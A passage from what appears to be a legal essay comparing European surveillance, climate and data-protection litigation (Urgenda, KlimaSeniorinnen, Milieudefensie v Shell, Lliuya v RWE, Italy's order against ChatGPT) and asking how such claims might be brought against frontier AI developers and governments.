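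Russia left the ECHR on 16 September 2022, ten months before the judgment. The court could still rule on earlier events, and it ordered Russia to pay Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. But the government had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022, and a Russian law passed that June barred the authorities from carrying out any of the court's judgments that became final after mid-March. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras by then, and it had fitted its whole network with live facial recognition by September 2020. The ruling can still influence members of the Council of Europe, whose courts have to take account of it.

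### Did the courts end mass surveillance?

Mass surveillance continued after these cases, although claimants sometimes describe them as its end. Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021) reports the Strasbourg ruling, but Britain still intercepts in bulk, under a warrant that a judge now has to approve. American agencies kept their programmes, and European data kept flowing to the United States, even though Schrems twice won the annulment of a data transfer agreement on which thousands of companies relied.

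Courts imposed procedures on mass surveillance rather than prohibiting it. The Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally...* interprets the Strasbourg ruling this way, as does *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)* (2022), which treats the judgment as a guide to how states may use such tools. The procedures have some value because a judge can refuse a British warrant, and Europeans can complain to an American body that did not exist before *Schrems II*. It is unknown whether agencies now read fewer people's messages, since the governments do not publish figures that would show it.

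A lawsuit over AI surveillance is therefore more likely to win conditions on its use than a ban. If an intelligence agency ran a frontier model over everything it intercepts, a request to prohibit the practice would probably fail, because the Strasbourg court has already accepted bulk interception. A request for independent approval, records, storage limits and a remedy would be supported by the court's own list of safeguards.

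The claimant could also argue that AI undermines an assumption in the 2021 judgment. The court considered the early stages of interception relatively harmless because computers discarded most messages and analysts read only a few. A model can read and summarise far more than any team of analysts, so its reading of a message could count as examination, the more serious stage. The rules on selectors could then apply to officials' instructions to the model. An instruction to look for one named person would need prior internal approval. An instruction to find "people who may be planning unrest" would be much harder to describe in a warrant, and a court might consider it too vague.

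Evidence would be hard to get, because agencies rarely disclose which tools they use. *Glukhin* helps claimants, because the court inferred that police had used facial recognition when the state kept no records and offered no other explanation. A claimant would still need some visible sign, such as a suspiciously fast arrest, or a leak like Snowden's.

All these conditions bind the agency that uses a model, not the company that built it, unless the company seeks limits of its own, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Schrems's litigation restricted a company, but only in where it could send data. If the CJEU annulled the third agreement, a European hospital might have to stop sending patient records to a model running in the United States. The developer could still offer the hospital the same model from a data centre in Europe, and the ruling would not prevent it from training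 new models.

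## Climate cases against governments

Climate claimants accuse governments of doing too little about harm that comes mostly from private power stations, factories and cars, whereas the surveillance claimants wanted governments to stop doing something. A claim about frontier AI would usually take the same form as the climate cases. Since 2019 climate claimants have won in the highest courts of the Netherlands and Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights, but the effects on emissions have been very uneven.

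### The Dutch order

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state alongside 886 co-plaintiffs. It asked the court to order the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 40%, or at least 25%, below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had aimed for a 30% cut until 2011, when it lowered its target to 20% as part of a joint EU effort. Both sides accepted the climate science and disagreed only about how fast to act.

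The district court in The Hague ordered a 25% cut in emissions in 2015 under Dutch negligence law. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018 on human rights grounds, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) dismissed the state's final appeal on 20 December 2019, with little more than a year left to comply.

The claim rested on Articles 2 and 8 of the ECHR, the rights to life and to private and family life. A state's positive obligations under both depend on a "real and immediate" risk to people. The government argued that climate change was too general a danger to count because it was global and threatened nobody in particular. The judges held that "immediate" means that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, not that it will happen soon. Articles 2 and 8 can protect a whole population, and under the precautionary principle a state must act even if the harm is not certain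 to occur.

The ECHR contains no emissions figures, so the judges decided how much the state had to do by reading the treaty in the light of international agreements and widely accepted science, as the Strasbourg court does. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had published a scenario for limiting warming to 2°C in which developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. Almost every government had since endorsed that range at the annual climate conferences. The Dutch state could not explain why a 20% cut was enough when it had once thought 30% necessary.

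The government also objected that judges were taking over political decisions. The Supreme Court answered that politicians decide climate policy and courts check whether they stay within the law, which in the Netherlands includes the ECHR. The order required only the smallest emissions cut in the accepted range and left the government to choose how to achieve it.

### "One small country makes no difference"

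The Netherlands emitted about half a percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and its government argued that extra emissions cuts would have no measurable effect on global temperature. Nearly every country could make the same argument, and if courts accepted it, they could not require those countries to cut emissions either.

The Dutch Supreme Court answered that under the UN climate convention, which the Netherlands had joined, each country is responsible for its own share, however small. It added that every cut in emissions helps, because the world can emit only a limited amount (the "carbon budget") before warming passes a given level.

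Other governments repeated the objection in Strasbourg, in the Swiss case described below. Romania doubted that one state could be held responsible for the cumulative result of a process that began more than a century ago. Ghent University's Human Rights Centre replied that Dutch, German and Belgian courts had already held states responsible in proportion to their own contributions. The Strasbourg judges agreed that a state cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to other states' emissions. The claimants also did not have to prove that Swiss action would have prevented the harm, because the judges applied the "real prospect" test from *E. and Others*.

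### Did the Netherlands comply?

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5% below the 1990 level, so the state narrowly met its 25% target. In 2019 they had been only about 18% below. The pandemic reduced road traffic in 2020, but the winter was also mild, and power companies burned much less coal, partly because gas was cheap. In 2021 emissions rose again, to about 24% below the 1990 level. The country would probably have missed the target without the pandemic, although exactly how much of the fall it caused is unknown.

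The order changed policy. The government required the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam to close at the end of 2019, five years early, and the target was met so narrowly that this closure may have made the difference. In April 2020 the government announced a larger package, including a limit on the output of the remaining coal plants. But the limit took effect only in January 2022, a year after the deadline, and the government lifted it that June when Russia cut gas supplies.

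### Germany and the freedom of the young

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and set yearly limits until then, but it included almost nothing on reductions after that date. The climate activist Luisa Neubauer and others, most of them young, challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court.

The court rejected their most obvious argument, that the state had failed in its duty to protect them from climate change. It gave the legislature wide latitude there and found that the Act did not fall below the minimum. The claimants won in March 2021 on a different argument, about liberty:

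1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, and parliament had given that duty content by adopting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal.
2. That goal implies a limited national carbon budget. An expert council that advises the government had put it at 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020.
3. The Act would allow Germany to use up most of that by 2030.
4. Emissions would then have to fall extremely fast, and since almost everything people do still causes emissions, the state would have to restrict nearly every freedom severely.
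5. Today's generous limits therefore already affect future freedom, and the state has to justify them now.

Someone aged 20 when the Act passed would have been 31 in 2030, and might then have faced strict limits on driving, heating and flying all at once because older people had used up the allowance. The court treated the lenient limits as something close to an interference with liberty, so it could apply a stricter test than it uses when a state merely does too little. It accepted that the budget figure was uncertain but did not think parliament could therefore ignore it.

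In a decision published on 29 April 2021, the court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the period after 2030. The cabinet approved a bill on 12 May, and the Bundestag passed it on 24 June. The new law required a 65% cut in emissions by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045, five years earlier than before. The court had not ordered the government to change the 2030 target. An election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls, so politicians had other reasons to hurry. In 2024 parliament loosened the law, removing the rule that a ministry had to present an emergency programme whenever its sector exceeded its yearly limit.

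### The Swiss women in Strasbourg

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous to women of their age and that Switzerland was doing too little to limit warming. Four members also complained individually. Swiss courts refused to examine the substance of the complaints, so the association and the four women took them to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

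On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that it had violated the right of access to a court (JURIST, *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case*, 2024). The dissenting judge, Tim Eicke of the United Kingdom, thought the majority had created a duty with no basis in the European Convention on Human Rights, and feared that litigation would distract governments from climate policy.

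The association had standing, but the four women did not. The ECHR does not allow complaints on behalf of the general public, and because climate change affects everyone, the judges worried that applying the usual standing rules loosely would let anyone sue. An individual must therefore show unusually severe exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The women belonged to a vulnerable group and suffered in the heat, but they had not shown a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve.

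An association has to meet different conditions. It must be lawfully established in the country, have the defence of people's rights against climate change as part of its purpose, and be able to represent those affected. It does not have to prove that any of its members could have sued alone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights justified this exception by the special features of climate change, including the need to share burdens between generations. An association bringing a case about frontier AI would have to persuade the court to make the same exception. It could argue that a catastrophic AI accident would also threaten everyone at once, and could leave nobody able to sue afterwards.

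The court did not decide the claim under Article 2, the right to life, which would have required it to settle whether warming posed a real and imminent risk to the lives of the association's members. It could reach the same result under Article 8, which covers serious effects on health, well-being and quality of life and imposes very similar duties.

They gave states little latitude over whether to fight climate change and how ambitious to be, but a wide choice of means. A state's authorities must:

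- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- set intermediate targets, by sector or otherwise, that could in principle achieve the overall goal;
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting those targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time and consistently when they write and apply the rules.

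Governments must also inform and consult the public, and help people adapt to warming that is already happening. Switzerland had never quantified its remaining emissions, had gaps in its legislation and had missed earlier targets. Reich's *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies* treats the duty as mainly procedural. This seems right for most of the requirements, but the one to aim for carbon neutrality is substantive, and good procedure alone could not satisfy it.

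### Switzerland's response

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations accusing the court of judicial activism and saying Switzerland already did enough. The government's response that August was milder, but it also considered Swiss climate policy sufficient and objected to the court's rules on associations. Some politicians wanted Switzerland to leave the ECHR (Heri 2025, *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*).

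The Committee of Ministers has reviewed the case three times. In March 2025 it noted a revised CO2 Act with targets up to 2030, but asked Switzerland to show that it had quantified its emission limits (Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025)). By September the committee had accepted that Switzerland had done so, "by a method of its choice", and strongly welcomed the new legislation. It also invited the government to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy. Three legal scholars criticised the committee for treating Switzerland as having effectively complied, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025).

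The Swiss parliament passed the revised CO2 Act in March 2024, a few weeks before the judgment, so the ruling deserves less credit for the legislation than the committee's praise implies.

On 30 September 2026 the government told the committee that it would not create the independent body. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern of resistance since 2024. In its latest decision, published on 4 December, the committee saw a risk that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target and asked how the government planned to meet it (Südostschweiz, *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*). It also welcomed an outside expert review that the government had commissioned, and asked how Switzerland would monitor its policy without a new body. *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026), written for the claimants and Greenpeace, reads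 the decision as a flat finding that Switzerland has not complied, but the decision was more mixed. The committee will return to the case by December 2027 (Blick, *«Aînées pour le climat»*, 2026).

The women have won a binding judgment and a process in which Switzerland must keep explaining itself, but no identifiable cut in emissions, because the court ordered none.

### Assessing the harm before granting a licence

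On the day of the Swiss ruling, the court also rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, a complaint by young Portuguese people against 33 states, as inadmissible (Cleary Gottlieb's *Human Rights and Climate Change* (2024)). Its next important climate judgment was *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, in October 2025. In 2016, Norway had licensed oil companies to explore in the Barents Sea without fully assessing the emissions from burning any oil they found. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained. The court again admitted the organisations' complaint and rejected the individuals' complaints as inadmissible.

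The court held that before a state authorises an activity that may seriously harm the climate, it must assess the effects in good time, in good faith and with the best available science. For oil production, the assessment must include the emissions from burning the oil, even abroad. The state must also consider whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations, and consult the public while refusing the project is still an option.

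Norway nevertheless won unanimously. A company that finds oil needs a further permit before it can produce any, and the judges were satisfied that Norway could and would make a full assessment at that stage.

This duty could help AI claimants because it requires a state to investigate a danger before anyone has proved how large it is. But it applies only where a state issues a licence, and states do not generally license the training of AI models. They approve data centres, but they usually examine noise, water and electricity use, not the models that companies will train there.

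A government that did license AI could also copy Norway's defence by arguing that training is like exploration, and that a full assessment before release is soon enough. Claimants would answer that a model can do harm before release, for example if it escapes from a test environment or someone steals it. Unlike drilling an exploration well, which does not burn the oil, a training run creates the thing people are worried about.

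### What states owe for private emitters

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges found that states have duties to protect the climate under both the climate treaties and customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has some of these duties.

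A state is responsible if it fails to take the regulatory steps a diligent government would take to limit emissions from companies operating there. The emissions themselves are not a breach by the state. The ICJ mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as acts that could make a state responsible. It also held that a state can be responsible for its own breach even though many states contribute to climate change. To get an order against a company, claimants have to sue it, as they did with Shell and RWE.

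The ICJ's opinion is not binding, but the Committee of Ministers cited it against Switzerland within two months. Its reasoning on private companies would apply well to AI developers, whose host states have the power to regulate them. But the ICJ was discussing environmental harm. An older rule forbids states from letting others use their territory to injure another state. A government could argue that this rule covers a dangerous AI system, but no court has decided the point.

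### Would the same arguments work for AI?

The climate claimants could rely on agreed science, an international target and a quantity that anyone can measure, whereas AI claimants have weaker versions of all three.

The IPCC's member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so a government that disputes them in court contradicts itself. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote with the backing of about 30 countries. Its first edition, in January 2025, found wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. A judge could still cite it to show that the danger is a serious possibility, and the Dutch reasoning on precaution does not require certainty. But the Dutch court knew how emissions cause harm and was unsure mainly about when and how badly, whereas AI experts also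 disagree about whether the worst outcomes would happen at all. Claimants would do better with narrower dangers that developers have measured themselves, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

No treaty sets a threshold for AI risk comparable to the 1.5°C limit on warming or a 25% cut in emissions. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires states to assess and reduce risks but does not set a limit on acceptable risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, and leading companies promised to set their own.

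This gap may matter less than it seems, because the 25% figure was not a binding treaty obligation either. The Dutch judges took it from a scientific report and from what governments had repeatedly said, and ordered only the minimum. An AI claimant could look for a similar minimum in practices that most governments and developers already accept, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. EU law already imposes duties of this kind on developers of the most capable models, so the argument would be more useful in a European state outside the EU that had no such law. It would be strongest against a government that had adopted safety rules and then dropped them without explanation, as the Dutch state had done with its 30% target.

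The feature of climate cases that is hardest to replace for AI is a measurable quantity. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet equally wherever someone emits it, so a court can add up tonnes, divide them between countries and check the total at the end of the year. The closest equivalent in AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter oversight if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold works as a rough way to decide which companies have extra duties, but a judge cannot use it to decide how much AI is too much, because developers keep getting more ability from the same computation, and two models of equal size can differ greatly in what they do.

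Without an equivalent of the carbon budget, the German argument fails at its second step, because claimants could argue but not show that letting AI develop freely now would make drastic controls inevitable later. The list of duties in the Swiss case is easier to adapt. Even without a figure for total risk, a court could require a government to set goals, publish evidence, update its rules and act in time, but it would be much harder to establish that the government had failed.

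The objection that one country makes no difference is also stronger for AI than for climate. Climate harm is additive, so a Dutch emissions cut helps a little whatever China does. If Britain stopped its developers from training a dangerous model, an American company might build a similar one a few months later, and the British public would be no safer. A government could argue that restraint made matters worse by giving the lead to less careful developers. The answer given in climate cases still works for accidents that a single model could cause, where the state hosting the developer controls the whole risk. It also has more force against the United States, but the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction there.

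## Climate cases against companies

The rulings against the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland left governments to deal with the companies behind most emissions, but some claimants have sued those companies directly. Judges in the Netherlands and Germany have accepted that a large emitter can owe a duty to the people it endangers, but no supreme court in Europe has yet ordered a company to cut its emissions.

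### The 45% order against Shell

In 2019 the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie and several other organisations sued Shell's parent company, then headquartered in The Hague. No statute required Shell to reduce its emissions, so the claimants relied on a rule in the Dutch Civil Code that makes it unlawful to break unwritten standards of proper social conduct. Judges applying the rule have to work out what a careful person or company would do. In the best-known case under this rule, from 1965, a man delivering Coca-Cola to an Amsterdam café left a cellar hatch open and a customer fell in. The judges considered how likely an accident was, how badly someone could be hurt and how easily the man could have prevented it.

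The district court in The Hague ruled in the Shell case on 26 May 2021 (English text in Milieudefensie's *The verdict*). The judges used the rights to life and private life to decide how much care Shell owed, which gave those rights horizontal effect, meaning effect between private parties. They also used the UN Guiding Principles to decide this, and held that it did not matter whether Shell had endorsed them. Under the Principles, companies should respect human rights whatever governments do, so Shell could not wait for new laws before acting.

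The judges expected a lot of Shell because the parent company set policy for about 1,100 companies, and the group's operations and products caused more emissions than many countries, including the Netherlands. They ordered Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. They took that percentage from the IPCC, which had found that cutting global emissions by a net 45% between 2010 and 2030 would give a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

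The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas, which made up about 85% of the total. Shell had to make the required cut in its own emissions, but only had to make a serious effort to reduce those of its customers and suppliers.

Shell argued that if it sold less oil, its rivals would sell more. The judges doubted this, citing research which found that each barrel left in the ground in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run.

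The order took effect at once, although Shell appealed. Later in 2021 Shell promised to halve the emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016. But it also moved its headquarters to Britain. By 2024 it had dropped a target for 2035 and its plan to let oil production decline slowly, and it aimed to sell 20–30% more liquefied natural gas by 2030. The order had set a deadline nine years away, so it was hard to show that Shell was disobeying.

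### Why the appeal court removed the number

On 12 November 2024, in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie*, the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order against Shell but upheld the company's duty to limit its emissions. The judges had no doubt that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right. They held that companies that contribute significantly to the problem and can help solve it must limit their emissions, even if no statute requires it. Shell argued that only lawmakers could make such decisions, but the judges replied that no legislator had said that complying with existing climate laws was enough.

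The claimants still lost on every point. A court can prohibit a future wrong only if there is a real threat that it will happen. Shell's own operations produced only about 5% of its total emissions by then. It had promised to cut those emissions by more than the claimants asked, and had already cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. Shell had weakened targets before, but the judges did not consider that enough to show a threatened breach.

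The judges could not find a percentage cut in customers' emissions that applied to Shell. The 45% figure is a global average across all sectors and fuels, and Shell sells no coal. If Shell supplied gas to a factory that had been burning another company's coal, Shell's emissions would rise even though global emissions would fall.

Milieudefensie also proposed figures for oil and gas alone, but the experts disagreed too much for the court to adopt any. Even in Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the necessary cuts ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency had changed its projected cut in oil from 35% to 28% within two years, and had never meant its projections to bind individual companies. In the Dutch case against the state, governments had endorsed a range for developed countries as a group, but there was no agreed range for oil companies.

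The claimants could not fill this gap with the precautionary principle. The appeal court held that the principle deals with uncertainty about the effects of an activity and does not let judges invent a standard for a private company when experts disagree about what it should be.

The judges also doubted that the order would work. About two thirds of the customer emissions came from oil and gas that Shell had bought from other producers, so Shell could comply by reselling less of it, but other traders would take over the business. An expert for Shell pointed out that the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001 affected the oil market for only a few months. The claimants had not shown that restricting one company's sales would reduce global emissions, so they had no legal interest in the order.

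The court suggested that Shell's investments in new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty of care, but nobody had asked it to rule on them. In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for new fields, according to its *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026). An advantage of this demand is that judges would not have to choose a percentage.

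The first case went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell told the judges a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive. The court checks only whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning adequately. It accepts no new evidence, but it could send the case to another appeal court. The case was still pending in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), and the court's advisers were due to publish an opinion around the end of the year. Insurance Journal (2026) expected the judgment in early 2027, and Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected it in the second or third quarter of that year.

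### A house in Peru and a German power company

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the German power company RWE, one of Europe's largest emitters. Warming melts the glaciers above Lake Palcacocha, about 25 km from his house in the city of Huaraz, and he feared that a flood wave from the lake would reach his home.

Lliuya asked RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house, not to cut its emissions. He set the share at 0.47%, his estimate of RWE's share of the world's historic emissions. The figure had fallen to 0.38% by the time of the final ruling, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. At that share, RWE would have to pay about €15,000 if the protective works cost €4 million. The principle mattered much more than the money, since a win would have let anyone with a similar problem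 make a similar claim against RWE.

Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against an imminent interference with their property. For example, if a neighbour's rotten tree leans over your garage, the neighbour has to pay to make it safe before it falls, even if nobody is at fault. The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because it did not consider RWE responsible for the danger under that section. The higher court in Hamm disagreed, took evidence and inspected the house and the lake.

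On 28 May 2025 the Hamm court accepted that a large emitter can be liable in principle. Such a company may have to take preventive measures, and if it refuses, a court can declare that it must pay in proportion to its emissions, even before any money is spent. But Lliuya had to prove a serious concern of imminent harm to his own property, and he could not. According to Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025), two court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood wave reaching the house within 30 years at 1%, and estimated that the water would be at most 20 cm deep and would not damage the structure. Lliuya's expert said that they had neglected the effect of thawing permafrost on the rock, and put the chance at 10% or even 20%.

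The court followed its own experts, whose estimate of a 1% chance over 30 years is roughly 1 in 3,000 per year. The claimant's figures amount to between 1 in 285 and 1 in 135 per year. Section 1004 contains no percentage, so it is unclear whether these higher figures would have been enough. The house also stood higher than many of those around it, so a neighbour might have had a better case. Because the claim failed at this stage, the court did not examine whether scientists could trace the danger to RWE's emissions, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) notes.

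RWE and the claimant's supporters describe the result differently. Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) presents it as a victory that protects people worldwide, whereas RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) describes a failed attempt to create a precedent. The court did not need its findings on liability to dismiss the claim, and they do not bind other German courts.

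In May 2026 Germany's highest civil court rejected climate claims by campaigners who wanted BMW and Mercedes-Benz to stop selling new combustion cars from late 2030. Chambers calls these the first final rulings by a top European civil court on whether companies have a civil duty to cut emissions. Claims like Lliuya's, for a share of the cost of protecting a particular property, may still be possible.

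### Due diligence laws

In these cases judges had to derive a duty from very general rules. Some newer statutes state companies' duties explicitly, which could save claimants from having to argue for a duty on the basis of such rules.

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers companies based there that, with their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm caused by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. If a company neglects this duty, a campaign group can give it three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. On 25 June 2026, in a case under this law, a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its products (Sarliève, *Courts Are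 Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). The company must also tighten its climate policies (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026).

The French law does not cover American AI developers' parent companies, and Mistral, the leading French developer, has too few employees to be covered. The law does cover large French companies that use AI, so a bank that bought a model from an American supplier might have to include the model's risks in its plan, and claimants could sue if it did not.

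The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, which included a common rule on compensation for victims, but amended it before companies had to comply. The amendment entered into force on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). Each country now decides whether victims can sue. Regulators can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the duties apply only from July 2029, according to White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned*. The amendment also removed the requirement to adopt a climate plan, which the appeal court in The Hague had expected to bind Shell from 2027.

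The directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies whose turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. It therefore probably covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic if they sell enough in Europe, but Mistral is too small. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its business partners, but generally not what customers do with a product. It clearly covers the working conditions of people who label training data for a supplier. To use it against a dangerous model, claimants would have to argue that training the model is one of the developer's own operations and threatens a right that the directive lists.

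### Suing an AI developer

Suppose an Amsterdam developer plans to release a model that could help criminals shut down hospital computer systems, and a Dutch foundation sues on behalf of the country's hospitals. The foundation would have a good chance of establishing a duty. The appeal court in the Shell case considered how serious the threat was, how much the company contributed to it and whether the company could help reduce it. A developer has far more control over its model than Shell has over the climate, so the case would also resemble the one about the cellar hatch. Complying with the EU's AI Act would not necessarily be enough to meet that duty.

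If the foundation asked a court to order a 45% cut in the risk of an attack, the claim would fail because there is no agreed measure of AI risk. The foundation would do better to ask for a specific precaution, such as letting outside experts test the model before release.

But if the developer had already promised such tests and was carrying them out, there would be no threatened breach, even if it had weakened its promises before. The foundation might have to wait until the developer abandoned the tests, perhaps a few days before release. The developer could also argue that criminals would use a rival's model instead, and the foundation would need evidence that the developer's model was more dangerous than those already available.

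A single hospital in Essen could instead follow Lliuya and ask the developer to pay part of the cost of better security. The hospital would not have to prove fault, but it would have to show a serious danger to itself. Suppose experts agreed on a 50% chance that criminals would use the model to shut down one German hospital within a year. Germany has about 1,900 hospitals, so the average risk to each would be about 1 in 3,800, lower than the risk the court found too small in Lliuya's case. The Dutch foundation would avoid this problem, because Dutch law lets it combine the interests of all the hospitals.

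A catastrophe that would kill everyone is different, because each person faces the whole risk. In December 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on BBC radio that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. Lliuya's expert gave the same range for the flood risk over the same period, but the court preferred the lower estimate of experts who had studied the site. Hinton's figure is a personal judgment, and a court's own experts would have no accepted method for confirming it.

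## Privacy claims against AI developers

Under the GDPR, a developer that trains a model on personal data without a lawful reason has broken the law, even if the model never harms anyone. A privacy claimant therefore does not have to derive a duty from general rules or predict what a model might do. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and companies train frontier models on enormous amounts of text copied from the internet, so most Europeans could plausibly claim that a developer has used theirs.

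Regulators can act without waiting for a complaint, and the best-known action against an AI developer began that way.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Italy's data protection regulator learned of it from the press and opened an investigation, which soon went well beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order restricting OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the regulator's later decision on the case, the order had four grounds:

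- OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

The GDPR lets regulators limit data processing without going to court first. An order from Italy's data protection authority took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The block protected Italian users from further data collection but did nothing for Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training.

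OpenAI's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April. Six days later, in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, and set later deadlines for two more. The table combines some of them:

| What the regulator demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, how it trained on their data | Published a fuller privacy policy and linked to it before sign-up |
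| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | Put forms online for people across Europe |
| Correct false information about people, or erase it if correction was technically impossible | Offered erasure on request and said that it was still researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests | Chose legitimate interests |
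| Ask users' ages and turn away minors | Refused children under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent agreed |
| Plan proper age checks by 31 May | Later chose an outside company, Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie |
| Run an information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the regulator | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing the content |

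ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, about four weeks after the order (Fortune, 2023). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, returning users saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new notices. OpenAI had changed its notices, forms and legal reasoning, but the regulator had not asked it to retrain or withdraw a model.

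### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks. The rest was €5.68 million for mishandling the 2023 campaign and €320,000 for failing to notify the regulator of the bug.

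The regulator did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had begun to apply only once Europeans discovered ChatGPT and started using it. The regulator answered that OpenAI needed a legal basis by 30 November 2022, because people in the EU could use its free, simple service from that first day. The first draft of OpenAI's assessment was dated 24 February 2023.

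The €9 million fine was therefore for OpenAI's failure to prepare and to inform people. The regulator did not decide whether the training itself was lawful or whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule. It treated both as continuing violations and referred them to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had by then set up a subsidiary in Ireland.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's main EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian regulator opened formal proceedings. The Italian regulator kept jurisdiction over the violations that it thought had ended before 15 February.

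The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The opinion says that if a company sets up a main establishment in the EU before a regulator has made its final decision, the case moves to the new lead regulator. The judge rejected the Italian regulator's view that the opinion covers only continuing violations. The board had written that the question arises "mainly" with those, and she saw no legal basis for excluding others. She also thought it illogical for a regulator's power to act to depend on the kind of violation, which the regulator can establish only by examining the merits.

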